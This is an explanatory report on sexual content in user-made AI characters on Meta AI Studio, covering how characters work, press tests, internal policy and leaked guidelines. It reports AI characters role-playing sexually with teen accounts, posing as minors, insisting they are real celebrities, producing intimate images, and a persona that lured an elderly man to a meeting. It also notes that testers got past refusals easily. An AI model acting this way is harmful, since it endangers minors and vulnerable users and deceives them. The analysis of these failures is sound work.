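# Sexual content in user-made AI characters: Meta AI Studio and the difficulty of moderating them

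## How user-made AI characters work, and a short history of Meta AI Studio

A user-made character is a chatbot persona that a user writes and may share with others. It runs on a language model that the platform supplies. The persona can be a study helper, a talking dog, a detective from a novel or a boyfriend. The start-up Character.AI opened its service to the public in 2022, and Meta, the company behind Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, followed with AI Studio in 2024. On both services, users soon created romantic partners, and some conversations with those characters became sexual.

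Moderating these characters differs from moderating posts, where the offending material is in the post itself. A character's maker publishes a short text, which may be innocent, and the model writes the sexual material later, in a private chat with someone else.

User-made characters also differ from a company assistant, such as Meta AI, which is the platform's own general chatbot and follows instructions the company writes. The two run on the same technology, as The Wall Street Journal reported in *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users—Even Children* (2025), so a weakness in the underlying model can appear in both.

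### Making a character, step by step

One harmless example is Bruno, a retired baker who helps people fix problems with their bread. His replies come from the base model, the language model that produces the replies of every character on the platform, so nobody has to train a new model to make him. He differs from the talking dog only in a page or so of text. When AI Studio opened, the base model was Llama 3.1, according to Meta (2024).

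The maker of a character started with a line of description, either written from scratch or adapted from a template. Meta's *AI Studio Handbook* (2024), a user guide to the new tool, explains that the software then generated a name, a tagline, four candidate pictures and a first draft of the character's behaviour. "A gruff retired baker who fixes people's bread" was enough to produce a working character called Bruno, which the maker could then revise.

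Most of the revision went into the persona instructions, the text that tells the base model who the character is and how it behaves. AI Studio split this text into three fields:

- The description covered who Bruno is and what he does.
- The instructions covered his manner: vocabulary, length of reply, use of emoji, subjects to avoid. Meta recommended the third person and short, firm commands. Bruno's might read: "Bruno is gruff but patient. He answers in two or three sentences. He refuses to discuss diets."
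- The example responses gave the model sample dialogue to imitate. A user asks why the loaf came out flat, and Bruno blames old yeast.

A test chat sat next to the form, so the maker could try a change at once.

The maker then wrote a greeting. Meta advised a line or two in the character's voice, ending in a question so that the user would know what to do next ("What went wrong with it this time?"). The maker could also add a few suggested openers for users who were stuck. Every character could produce images on request and remember earlier conversations. Web search was optional, as was a setting that let the character send images unasked. Because characters have memory, a divorce that a user mentions one week can come up again the next. After a month, Bruno can behave rather differently with two users even if the maker has changed nothing.

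Last, the maker set the audience to "Only Me", "Close Friends" or "Everyone". Bruno needed no approval if the maker chose "Only Me". With either of the other settings, pressing "Publish" sent Bruno to a review queue, and Meta notified the maker once the character went live. A maker who chose "Everyone" could make Bruno discoverable on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. If the maker later edited Bruno, the last published version stayed in use while the new one waited for approval.

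Suppose a stranger tells Bruno that her dough won't rise. In the usual design of such products, the platform combines its own rules, the persona instructions, anything in memory, the conversation so far and her new message into one text. The base model generates a plausible continuation of that text, and the platform shows it under Bruno's picture. A message filter, a separate program that classifies messages and blocks those that break the rules, may check her message, the reply or both. When she writes again, the process repeats with a slightly longer text.

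The model receives both the platform's rules and the maker's persona as text, which adds to the habits it learned in training. When the two conflict, the model tends to follow the platform's rules but isn't certain to. The persona instructions also stay the same length while the conversation grows. If someone flirts with the baker for an hour, their own messages make up more and more of the text the model is continuing, and so help shape the character's replies.

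People who made characters on AI Studio could not see the messages that others exchanged with those characters, Sydney Bradley reported in *Meta's new AI chatbots are already getting weird — and horny*, a Business Insider article published the week AI Studio opened. Someone who starts a group on a forum can read what goes on in it, but with these characters only the user and the platform can notice that a conversation has gone wrong.

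### Where a platform can step in

A platform can intervene in five ways. It can set written rules on which personas and conversations it allows; in launch week, a Meta spokesperson told Bradley that the company did not permit characters with "overly sexual attributes". Before publishing a character, it can review the name, picture and instructions and reject the character. During a conversation, the base model's training and the platform's instructions can lead the model to refuse a request, and the message filter can block a reply. The platform can also restrict access by age. In spring 2025, 404 Media found that minors' accounts got an error message in place of the AI Studio page, while adult accounts could still open it. Finally, the platform can remove characters already in circulation, as Meta did with a chatbot claiming to be the real MrBeast, a YouTube star, after Bradley asked about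 it.

Bruno would pass the rule and the review without trouble. A user could still spend the evening trying to seduce him.

### From Character.AI to AI Studio

Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, had designed the chatbot model LaMDA at Google. They opened a public beta on 16 September 2022, about ten weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Users wrote characters and published them for others, many of them based on fictional characters or celebrities. By January 2024 the site had 3.5 million visitors a day, the great majority of them aged 16 to 30.

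On 27 September 2023, at its yearly Connect event, Meta introduced Meta AI and its first 28 AI characters, which it had created itself, some with the faces of celebrities. Meta's *Introducing New AI Experiences Across Our Family of Apps and Devices* lists Snoop Dogg as a Dungeon Master, Tom Brady as a wisecracking sports debater and Kendall Jenner as a "ride-or-die companion", so the product included chatbots meant as company rather than as tools from its launch.

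Meta announced AI Studio on the same occasion. At that point Meta was using it to build its own characters, and a version for people who don't code was still to come. Meta (2023) reasoned that people would want different AIs for different purposes, rather than all using one super-intelligent AI, and might want to make their own. The company also promised red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system break its rules to find weaknesses, and guardrails around inappropriate conversations.

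Meta announced AI Studio in 2023. According to a later account in The Wall Street Journal, it also loosened its rules that year on what its chatbots could say in romantic role-play. The press tested user-made characters only later, after AI Studio had opened to the public, but reporters tried Meta's own characters in 2023. Fortune (2023) asked Coco, who had the face of the dancer Charli D'Amelio, for her favourite Dunkin' order. Coco replied that she didn't really go there and that coffee made her jittery. D'Amelio had a multi-year partnership with Dunkin'. The exchange was not sexual, but it shows a character producing a line that its owner can hardly have wanted, even though there were only 28 such characters and a celebrity's business interests were at stake.

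AI Studio opened to the public in the United States on 29 July 2024. It included two products. Anyone could invent a character, and Instagram creators could set up an AI version of themselves to answer messages from fans. Creators can see more of how their AI is used than people who invent characters can, because they can read what fans send to their inbox.

Meta dropped the celebrity characters at the same time. They had lasted ten months, according to Android Authority's *Meta AI celebrity chatbots have been exactly as popular as you'd expect* (31 July 2024). Futurism noted that the chats remained for a while, with an AI-generated picture in place of the celebrity's face. The switch to user-made characters was a much bigger change for moderation than it looked, because Meta had been responsible for 28 personas that it wrote itself and now had to deal with however many its users wrote.

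Around the start of 2025, a number of AI-generated Instagram and Facebook profiles created by Meta went viral, and many people mistook them for a new release. 404 Media pointed out that Meta ran the profiles itself, that they were well over a year old, and that they had not posted since April 2024, after almost all users ignored them. The outrage over them is therefore poor evidence about user-made characters.

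In January 2026, Meta halted teenagers' use of its AI characters, as Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Meta abruptly halts teen access to its AI characters*. Adults kept their access. Meta made a larger change on 10 August 2026, announcing in a notice added to its old launch post that people could no longer create or edit characters in AI Studio. Existing characters and chats stay active. Meta said it was shifting effort to products built on Muse Spark, a newer model, and the notice contains nothing about safety.

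As of late 2026, nobody can make a new character for AI Studio, but people can still chat with existing ones. There are no new characters to review before publication, and makers can no longer rewrite a character if they regret its tone. Controlling conversations, restricting access by age and removing characters still matter as much as before. Meta is also moving the old characters to its latest model infrastructure, so persona instructions tested on Llama 3.1 may well produce different replies now.

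Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and agreed to sell assets to Disney. The company said its reasons for filing included high costs and possible liability from litigation.

### Why sexual characters appear without anyone planning them

The examples in Meta's handbook are wholesome: a survival game, a college-entry tutor, a writing assistant and a chatbot to vent to. Nothing in it suggests making romantic partners, but users had made them within days of the launch. Bradley, a reporter who browsed the characters that week, joked that she had acquired six boyfriends and four girlfriends after one day.

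The first cause is user demand. According to The Wall Street Journal, Meta's product staff repeatedly failed to steer people towards planning holidays, talking about sport and getting help with history homework. The newspaper reported that people mainly used the personas for "companionship", which it said often had romantic overtones. It relied on unnamed people familiar with the work and gave no figures. Companionship is also a broad term that covers lonely people who want someone to talk to and have not asked for sex. Meta objected that the Journal's test conversations were manipulative and unlike the way most people use AI companions. This objection concerns how far users take a conversation, and largely doesn't address why they use the personas.

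The tool then makes meeting the demand almost effortless. Meta's handbook opens with "There's no limit to what you can create!", which was close to true of the form, even though the policy page ruled some things out. A user can enter "devoted boyfriend" as easily as "gruff retired baker", and the software was built to draft a name, a tagline and a choice of pictures from whatever description it got. A character also doesn't need an overtly sexual persona to end up in a sexual conversation. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, including romantic fiction, so an affectionate persona and a willing user can be enough. Counting the characters with suggestive names would therefore understate the problem.

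Promotion probably adds to it. In launch week Bradley came across a character called "Gay Bestie" that appeared to have sent 31,000 messages already, and the Journal later found Meta recommending certain user-made characters as "popular". If popularity means use, such a list will favour the characters people talk to longest. That gives companions an advantage over a baking adviser, whose users leave once their problem is solved. Makers can see which characters do well and write more like them.

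It is hard to tell how strong that loop was on AI Studio. The Journal found that the vast majority of the "popular" characters it reviewed would enter sexual scenarios with adults, which fits the idea that romantic characters become the most popular. But unpopular characters might have behaved the same way, because all the characters shared a base model and Meta had reportedly made an exception to its ban on explicit content for romantic role-play. Separating the two explanations would have required testing characters that nobody was recommending, and the Journal did not report such a comparison.

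## What reporters found when they tested Meta's characters

Most of what the public knows about sexual conversations with Meta's characters comes from reporters who opened accounts, chose characters and chatted with them. Four news organisations did this between August 2024 and August 2025. Their methods differed too much to combine their results, and Meta said the largest test did not represent ordinary use.

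### Mostly polite refusals in launch week

Bradley ran the first and smallest test, spending one day messaging characters she found while browsing Instagram. She didn't sample them systematically or count how many responded inappropriately.

Some of the characters turned romantic immediately, and two asked the reporter out. When she asked one called "Vixen gf" whether it was her girlfriend, it said yes and, unprompted, described the two of them in a dimly lit bedroom.

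When Bradley brought up sex, the characters generally declined, often politely. A boyfriend character named Ash told her they should wait. A vampire named Eric went further, and she described the result as perhaps "steamy PG-13 erotica" but not pornography.

Meta responded that its policy prohibits overly sexual characters and promised to keep the service free of content that broke its rules. The only removal Bradley reported was of a fake MrBeast, for impersonation. She mentioned no removals of girlfriend or boyfriend characters, though "Vixen gf" seems like a plausible candidate for removal under a rule about sexual attributes.

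The Wall Street Journal found far more willing characters a few months later, and it isn't clear why. The Journal's longer testing may explain part of the difference, since months of testing give a character more chances to fail than a day of browsing. Meta may also have loosened its restrictions in between. The Journal reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, complained in autumn 2024 about how strict the conversational guardrails were. But it traced the exception for romantic role-play to the aftermath of a hacker conference in 2023, well before Bradley's test. To find out what changed, someone would have had to send the same messages to the same characters on both dates.

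### Banned names in plain view

In January 2025 NBC News reported finding two dozen user-made characters whose identity alone broke AI Studio's rules, according to ARPU's summary of the investigation, *Meta's AI Chatbot Tool Abused to Create Bots Depicting Hitler, Jesus*. The rules barred religious figures, real people who hadn't given permission, anyone who had died within the past hundred years, and trademarked fictional characters. The characters NBC found included Adolf Hitler, Muhammad, Donald Trump, Harry Potter and Elsa from *Frozen*.

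Many of the characters had slightly misspelt names and pictures that only loosely resembled the original. The picture for "Taylor Swif" showed a brunette with a guitar, but its greeting gave the name as Taylor Swift, spelt correctly. The character exchanged more than 2,000 messages with Instagram users before Meta removed it. A Spanish-speaking "Jes", with a picture of Jesus, had exchanged more than 644,000 messages.

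Meta removed the characters that NBC had pointed out, said it was improving its detection, and reminded users that they could report others. Other characters imitating the same figures stayed up. Deleting a character also doesn't stop another user from making a new one from the same idea. NBC's list included a MrBeast character, five months after Meta had removed one at Bradley's prompting.

Hardly any of these findings concern sex, but a character's identity is easier to moderate than its behaviour. A reviewer can recognise a Hitler character from the form its maker filled in, but has no way of recognising a baker character that will turn sexual after forty messages. Futurism, covering the same findings, pointed out that Meta claimed to review every character before it went live. If that review let Hitler through, it can hardly have been reliable at stopping characters that become sexual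 only in conversation. This is an inference, and NBC's count of two dozen characters doesn't give a failure rate, because we don't know how many the reporters looked at.

The search also turned up romantic characters. ARPU describes one called "Linda: Girl Obsessed with You", whose greeting told the user that she had been thinking about them all day and offered company. NBC News' *Meta shuts down AI character accounts on Facebook, Instagram after outcry* (2025), which is mainly about Meta's own characters, reports that female "girlfriend" characters were among the most popular user-made ones on Instagram. Anyone could have seen both the greeting and the popularity of these characters without sending a message.

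### Hundreds of conversations, with accounts of different ages

The Wall Street Journal's much larger investigation began in January 2025 and was published on 26 April, according to *Incident 1040*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. The newspaper set out to check after hearing from people familiar with the matter that Meta's own staff were worried. Over several months, its reporters held hundreds of test conversations with Meta AI, the company's assistant, and with user-made characters, varying the scenario and the user's age. Some test accounts were registered on Instagram as belonging to 13-year-olds, while in other conversations the tester stated an age.

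When testing began, Meta AI took part in sexual role-play with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, even when the tester opened by giving an age and a school grade. It often refused or suggested something innocent, like building a snowman, but The Wall Street Journal found that testers could regularly get past those refusals with little effort.

Meta had also licensed celebrity voices for the assistant. According to the Journal's sources, it had first assured the actors that it would keep their voices out of sexually explicit conversations. The Journal's testers were still able to have such conversations with the assistant in those voices. In one, a tester asked what would happen if the police walked in on the wrestler and actor John Cena with a 17-year-old fan, and the assistant, speaking as Cena, narrated his arrest for statutory rape. The model could evidently name the crime it was acting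 out, which makes the failure harder to explain as an inability to recognize what kind of scene it was in.

The user-made characters needed less prompting. Most of the "popular" ones the Journal reviewed accepted sexual scenarios with adults, and one opened with a joke about being "friends with benefits". Others, with more overtly sexual names, tried to steer the conversation towards sexting.

Some characters posed as minors. One popular character presented itself as a 12-year-old boy and went along with an adult's talk of dating. Another described itself as a girl in her third year of high school, told a reporter based in Oakland, California, that it was from there too, and then proposed meeting at a real café within six blocks of him. After the reporter said he was 43 and asked the character to direct the story, it wrote a romance between the two of them.

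The most informative finding about moderation concerns a schoolgirl character whose name made its sexual purpose obvious. In February the Journal gave Meta transcripts in which the character steered towards sexual fantasies while playing a child, but it was still available two months later. Meta was able to take characters down, since it had removed the fake MrBeast after Bradley wrote in and the characters on NBC's list after NBC did. The finding about the schoolgirl character doesn't depend on how a tester behaved in conversation, because anyone with an adult account could check whether it was still there.

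The Journal doesn't explain the delay. Somebody may have mislaid the report, or Meta may not have regarded the character as a clear violation. The newspaper found that the company still allowed adults to have romantic role-play with characters that described themselves as high-school aged. The second explanation would be worse in a way, because a faster review team would not have helped.

After the Journal shared its findings, Meta restricted sexual role-play between Meta AI and registered teen accounts and sharply curbed explicit audio in the celebrity voices. Some user-made characters that had claimed to be minors began to describe themselves as "ageless", though not consistently. When the Journal tested again in the days before publication, Meta AI still often allowed romantic scenarios with users who said they were underage.

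### Celebrities who flirted first

Jeff Horwitz, who reported the Journal's story, was working for Reuters by August 2025. Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* identified dozens of characters that used the names and faces of stars, including Swift, Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway and Selena Gomez. Reuters spent several weeks testing how the characters behaved.

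The characters often insisted that they were the real people they were based on. They routinely made sexual advances and often invited the tester to meet them. When asked for intimate pictures, the characters based on adults generated photorealistic ones. Reuters also found publicly available characters based on child celebrities, one of which produced a lifelike, inappropriate picture of a 16-year-old actor.

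Users had made many of these characters with AI Studio. A Meta employee, a product leader in the company's generative AI division, had made at least three, including two "parody" versions of Swift. She had also made other sexually themed characters that weren't based on celebrities. According to figures displayed by her chatbots, users had interacted with them more than 10 million times. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said that she had created them as part of product testing.

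That number covers all of her characters together, so the two Swifts account for an unknown part of it. One devoted user can produce thousands of interactions, and Reuters could not tell how many were sexual. Still, the total is too large for these to have been obscure experiments that only a reporter would have found.

Meta took the employee's characters down shortly after Reuters began testing them. Just before publication, it deleted about a dozen of the celebrity characters, some labelled as parody and some not. Stone declined to comment on the removals.

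He said Meta's tools should not have created intimate images of the adults or any images of the child celebrities, and he blamed the lingerie pictures on failures to enforce the company's own policies. (Reuters found that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, would also produce pictures of celebrities in their underwear.) Meta's rules prohibited "direct impersonation", but he said celebrity characters were acceptable if the company had labelled them as parodies.

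This defence is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. In 2024 a Meta spokesperson told Bradley that users could not create AIs of living public figures without their permission. Some of the characters Reuters found had no parody label, and some of the dozen that Meta deleted did have one. A label on a profile is also of limited use when the character keeps telling the user that she really is Taylor Swift.

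### Meta's objection to the tests

In April 2025, Meta criticized the Journal's method much more harshly than it later criticized Reuters' findings on celebrities. It called the testing manipulative and unrepresentative. A spokesman said the use described was so manufactured that it was "not just fringe, it's hypothetical", and complained about people who spend hours manipulating the products. Meta estimated that sexual content made up 0.02% of the responses that users under 18 received from Meta AI and AI Studio over a 30-day period, according to Ha (2025) in *Meta’s celebrity-voiced chatbots allegedly engaged in sexually explicit conversations with minors*.

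Meta is right that the Journal's tests were not representative. A share of 0.02% is one response in 5,000. If the Journal had held 300 conversations of fifty replies each, all from minors' accounts, about three of the 15,000 replies would have been sexual at Meta's rate. The Journal evidently saw many more than that, so its testers were not behaving like the average teenager on Instagram. They were trying to get sexual replies, and the article itself compares their tactics to red-teaming.

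But the percentage is less reassuring than it appears. It measures the share of responses that were sexual, when the more natural question is how many young people had a sexual conversation. A large number of answers about homework would lower that share without protecting anyone. Ha's report doesn't give the total number of responses. If minors received 100 million that month, a figure chosen only for illustration, 0.02% would be 20,000 sexual responses. The estimate also depends on Meta's own judgement of what counts as sexual, and it leaves out adults, who had the freest access to the user-made characters.

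The charge of manipulation is weaker, because the tester's behaviour can't have produced several of the findings. A character's greeting arrives before the user has typed anything, so the flirtatious greeting from "Linda" went to everyone who opened the chat. The joke about friends with benefits may also have been a greeting, and either way the Journal reports that the character began the conversation with it. Other characters pushed towards sexting without prompting, and the supposed schoolgirl from Oakland proposed the café before the reporter had given his age.

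The complaint is stronger where testers had to ask for the content. Meta AI often refused at first, and many users would not have persisted after a refusal. Reuters likewise got the intimate pictures of celebrities by requesting them. Still, requesting a picture takes one message rather than hours of conversation.

Meta's own staff had reached similar conclusions. According to the Journal, one employee wrote in an internal note that red-teaming had produced multiple examples of the AI breaking its rules "within a few prompts", even when the tester claimed to be 13. Staff had also warned, when the company loosened its rules on romantic role-play, that adults would gain access to sexualised underage characters and minors to chatbots willing to act out sex with them. The Journal attributes that warning to unnamed people familiar with the episode, so readers have to rely on the newspaper's account.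 The note is stronger evidence because the Journal quotes it directly and the employee had no obvious interest in making the product look bad.

Reuters also documented the case of an ordinary user, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey whose cognition had declined after a stroke. He exchanged messages with "Big sis Billie", a character created by Meta itself, and the whole transcript is about a thousand words long. According to the Reuters story, reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, he never expressed a wish for romantic role-play. The character still said it had romantic feelings for him, repeatedly assured him that it was real and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he fell on his way to meet it and died three days later, a month before Meta's spokesman used the word "hypothetical".

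This is one case, the character was not user-made, and the messages were romantic rather than explicit. But it is a counterexample to the claim that such behaviour appears only when someone sets out to provoke it. Four months after the death, a Reuters reporter chatted with Billie and other Meta personas. The characters moved from small talk to questions about his love life, and routinely offered themselves as partners unless he firmly turned them down.

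In August 2025, when asked about an internal rule that had permitted romantic conversations with children, Stone acknowledged that Meta's enforcement had been inconsistent. His statement was much closer to the Journal's reporting than to Meta's original response to it.

*Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots* (Constantin, 2026) relayed WIRED's finding that hundreds of contractors on a Meta project had also posed as teenagers, to test how ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI handled suicide, drugs and sex. Meta presumably thinks such tests are informative, since it commissioned them on its competitors' chatbots. That doesn't make the Journal's conversations typical, because red-teaming isn't meant to show what typical users do.

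### How much a few hundred conversations can show

The reporters' tests show that the failures were possible, much as officials can send a teenager to buy beer and show that a shop sells alcohol to minors, even if most of its customers are adults. The tests also show that the failures were easy to find, because the testers used the same apps as everyone else, including 14-year-olds, and Meta itself recommended some of the characters.

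Estimating how often Meta's characters produce sexual content would require testing a random sample, giving each character the same prompts, and recording refusals as carefully as sexual replies. None of the four investigations did this. The Journal reviewed characters that Meta promoted as popular, which helps show what users are likely to meet but is a poor guide to the rest of the catalogue. It gave no figure for its "vast majority." Reuters chose characters based on celebrities. Reporters also tend to print the most alarming exchanges and leave out the dull ones.

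Even a perfect sample of characters would show only how they respond to a given script. The prevalence of sexual conversations also depends on how often real users write similar messages, how old those users are and how long they continue. Only Meta can calculate the rate, because this information is in chat logs that neither reporters nor the characters' makers can see.

Small tests can also make Meta's characters look safer than they are. If one conversation in a thousand goes badly wrong, a reporter who holds a hundred conversations has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. At the same rate, a service that hosts a million conversations a day would produce a thousand failures daily. Bradley's mostly polite characters are therefore weak evidence that AI Studio was under control in its first week.

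The two largest investigations, by the Journal and Reuters, are also less independent than they appear, because Horwitz wrote both. He later shared a 2026 Pulitzer Prize with his colleague Engen Tham for their Reuters reporting on Meta, and his record is a reason to trust the transcripts. But he probably tested the characters in similar ways at both newsrooms, so agreement between the two investigations is slightly weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated reporters.

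The press reports get some support from *Meta AI*, a risk assessment by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for families. It describes tests with teen accounts after Meta had made its fixes. The testers found that Meta filtered sexual content much better than before but still did not always block explicit role-play. Tests like these are more useful than further shocking transcripts because they compare the product with its earlier state and can show improvement.

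They also go out of date, because Meta is moving the surviving AI Studio characters to newer model infrastructure. The most recent published test was of Muse, Meta's newer chatbot, rather than a user-made character. *No One Is Like This* (Cole, November 2026) reports that a tester named Vanniall tried a boundary-pushing fan scenario on Muse to see whether it would stop her. Muse encouraged her and sexted while playing real people. One tester's experience is weak evidence of how often this happens, but Reuters had found sexual role-play in the name of a real person on AI Studio fifteen months earlier.

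## Deciding what sexual content to allow

A platform has to decide what breaks its rules before it can review characters or filter messages. Meta changed its position on sexual content several times between 2023 and 2026. For part of that period, its staff worked from rules that were looser than any published on its website.

### How Meta's rule loosened

The Wall Street Journal reports that Meta at first put tight limits on racy conversation, which suited a company with users of all ages and income from advertising. Meanwhile, start-ups were releasing many companion apps that produced sexual text and pictures on demand.

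In 2023 Defcon, a large hacker conference, held a competition to make several companies' chatbots misbehave. Meta's was much harder to provoke than its rivals, a good result by the usual standards of red-teaming, but it was also more boring. Product managers later told staff that Zuckerberg was upset with the team for being too cautious. The team then loosened the limits and, among other changes, exempted romantic role-play from the ban on explicit content.

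The Journal learned of the exception from people familiar with the decision and did not print its wording, so it isn't clear how much romance a conversation needed before the exception applied. Even so, the exception must have removed a large part of the ban. Under such a rule, Bruno the baker should refuse a user who asks for explicit text without any romantic lead-up, but the ban no longer applies if the user spends an hour courting him first, because the conversation is then a romantic role-play. People mainly used the service for companionship, so a good share of the requests for sexual content would have come during romantic role-play.

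The exception also explains how Meta could tell Bradley in July 2024 that it prohibited characters with "overly sexual attributes" while its characters had explicit conversations. Because the public rule covered a character's persona and the internal exception covered its chats, a girlfriend character with a modest picture and a bland description could comply with the rule and still have the explicit conversations that the exception allowed. Meta's guide for parents described its generative AI tools as "available to everyone" and mentioned guidelines on what the models could produce. According to the Journal, the guide avoided mentioning companionship or romantic role-play.

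### The argument inside Meta in early 2024

Much of what the public knows about the internal dispute comes from a lawsuit. New Mexico's attorney general, Raul Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram, and obtained employees' emails and messages through legal discovery. A filing made public on 26 January 2026 cites some of them, according to *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), a Reuters story carried by DZRH News. Those with dates are from January to March 2024, several months before the public could use AI Studio.

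Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote in January that creating and marketing underage romantic AIs for adults was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global safety head, agreed that safety staff should push to stop adults from creating such companions, because "it sexualizes minors". Nick Clegg, who ran global policy until early 2025, feared that teenagers might come to use the companions mainly for sexual interactions. He asked whether Meta wanted its products to be known for that, and he considered a public backlash inevitable.

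In February, an employee whose name is redacted in the filing relayed Zuckerberg's view that sexually explicit chat should be off limits to "at least younger teens", and that Meta should stop adults from using underage characters for romance. According to a summary of a 20 February meeting, he asked for rules "less restrictive than proposed", presented in terms of choice and non-censorship, with adults free to have racier conversations about sex. These positions are compatible, since he could want both more freedom for adults and a firm limit for children.

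The March messages are harder to reconcile with a firm limit. Two employees wrote that Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls for the chatbots. One explained that staff had "pushed hard" for a way for parents to turn the AI off, but that the generative AI group's leaders had refused, citing a decision by "Mark". In the same exchange, employees mentioned work on romance chatbots that would be open to users under 18.

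DZRH News notes that the cited documents include nothing Zuckerberg wrote himself. The remark about parental controls comes from an employee reporting what other managers had attributed to him. Managers have a reason to invoke the chief executive when they want to end an argument, so the message is better evidence that Meta refused the controls than that Zuckerberg personally refused them.

Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, accused the state of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". He said even those documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit AIs be kept from younger users and that adults not create underage ones for romance. He has a point, since a state suing a company will quote the messages that help its case, and the February message does support Meta's reading. But the reply Reuters quoted doesn't address the parental controls, and the phrase "at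 least younger teens" doesn't account for 16- and 17-year-olds.

Meta's defence also raises the question of why the company still allowed romances between adults and underage characters in April 2025 if Sinha, Davis and Zuckerberg all opposed them in early 2024. By the Journal's account, the leaders of the AI product were comfortable at that point with the balance they had struck. Either nobody turned Zuckerberg's instruction into a rule, or somebody did and the rule had little effect. The published messages don't show which.

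According to the Journal, ending romantic conversation was never an option, so safety staff lobbied for narrower changes: stopping characters from posing as minors and cutting off minors' access to any chatbot capable of sexual role-play. Zuckerberg at first vetoed a proposal to limit companions to older teens. In late 2024, after more senior executives had joined the lobbying, he approved barring registered teen accounts from user-made characters. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards. In January 2026, Meta suspended teenagers' access to all its AI characters until, it said, an updated version with parental controls was ready. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* noted that he had allegedly rejected these controls earlier.

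### The guidelines that Reuters revealed

Reuters published a more detailed version of Meta's rules on 14 August 2025 in *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025). It had obtained a confidential document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document defined what behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products, as the blogger Simon Willison (2025) noted.

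Contractors usually compare sample replies with the examples in the company's guidelines and mark each reply as acceptable or not. The company then uses those marks to train or check the model. An example listed as "acceptable" in the guidelines can therefore influence how the chatbot behaves with everyone.

The standards allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They did not allow chatbots to describe sexual actions to a child during role-play, according to TechCrunch's *Leaked Meta AI rules show chatbots were allowed to have romantic chats*. One approved reply answered a user who had mentioned still being in high school, and another paid an intimate compliment to an eight-year-old.

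The document covered much more than romance. Salon's *Meta let its AI chatbot creep on young children* reports that it allowed chatbots to argue for racist claims about intelligence, and to publish false stories if they labelled them untrue. The article also describes the rules on sexualised pictures of celebrities. If a user asked for a topless picture of Taylor Swift, the chatbot could instead offer one of her holding an enormous fish. Someone had evidently thought carefully about how to decline such requests politely, so it seems less likely that the passages on children were written in haste.

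Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and gave more than one account of the passages about minors. Stone called the examples erroneous and told TechCrunch that someone had added "erroneous and incorrect notes and annotations" to the underlying document, which Meta had since removed. A representative told Engadget that the passages were hypotheticals rather than actual policy.

Neither explanation is very convincing. Meta's legal, policy and engineering teams had approved the standards, according to Salon, so either all three missed the supposed errors or someone added them after the approval. Calling the examples hypothetical doesn't help much, because contractors rely on hypothetical cases to apply a written standard. The document's rule, which permits romance with a child but forbids sexual description, also resembles what the New Mexico messages describe. In March 2024 employees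 were discussing romance chatbots for minors, while Meta's leadership had reportedly given an instruction to block "explicit" conversations with younger minors. Staff trying to accommodate both would be expected to write roughly this rule. This is an inference from a few messages, and Meta may have better evidence of a mistake than it has published.

Stone said Meta no longer allowed flirtatious or romantic conversations with children. In his published statements, he did not mention adults, whose access to romantic role-play Meta had confirmed four months earlier.

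### What other platforms chose

Other companies' policies on sexual content range from a ban on romance to almost no rules about text. The table includes dates because several of these policies have changed at least once.

| Service | Rule on sexual or romantic text | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Clampdown on racier chats | Soon after its launch in 2022 |
| OpenAI's custom GPTs | No sexually explicit or suggestive tools, no romantic companions | January 2024 |
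| ChatGPT | Erotica restricted, adult mode on hold | September 2026 |
| Meta's AI Studio characters | Romantic role-play allowed for adults, explicit content included | April 2025 |
| Meta's Muse | Adult conversation allowed for users aged 18 and over | October 2026 |
| xAI's companions | More sexually explicit characters on offer | October 2025 |
| Chub | Very little moderation of text | January 2024 |

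### Banning it

The closest thing OpenAI has had to user-made characters is custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that follow instructions written by users. When the company opened a store for them on 10 January 2024, its policy excluded GPTs "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship". It also warned makers against tools that might be inappropriate for minors, including sexually explicit or suggestive ones.

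The part about companionship is well drafted because it concerns a character's purpose, which a reviewer can often tell from the name and instructions, so nobody has to decide when romance becomes sex. Still, TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new AI store is struggling*, which quotes the policy, reports that the store had a problem with AI girlfriends. OpenAI now plans to retire custom GPTs in favour of plugins. The standard retirement date for affected business workspaces is 11 December 2026, according to OpenAI's *Appealing a GPT restricted from sharing*.

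The best argument for a ban is that it works without knowing anyone's age. A 13-year-old who has lied about her date of birth gets the same refusal as a 40-year-old. A ban also suits advertisers and simplifies reviewers' work, since they don't have to decide whether a scene is romantic enough to qualify for an exception.

Strict limits on sexual content also affect adults. Someone who wants help with a love scene in a novel may get a lecture, and Meta's experience at Defcon suggests that a model trained to be very cautious can become tedious on other subjects too. Some users also move to other services. *Meta and OpenAI have spawned a wave of AI sex companions* (Weiss and Sternlicht, 2024) includes an interview with the founder of Chub, who uses the name Lore and said he had built the site because of Character.AI's restrictions.

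Bans on large platforms push some users to other sites. This is a real drawback, but a weaker objection than it seems, because some of the people turned away will never look for a specialist site or pay for a subscription. Instagram also reaches teenagers who weren't looking for a sexual chatbot, and a ban there can protect them even if determined adults find what they want elsewhere.

### Sexual text for adults only

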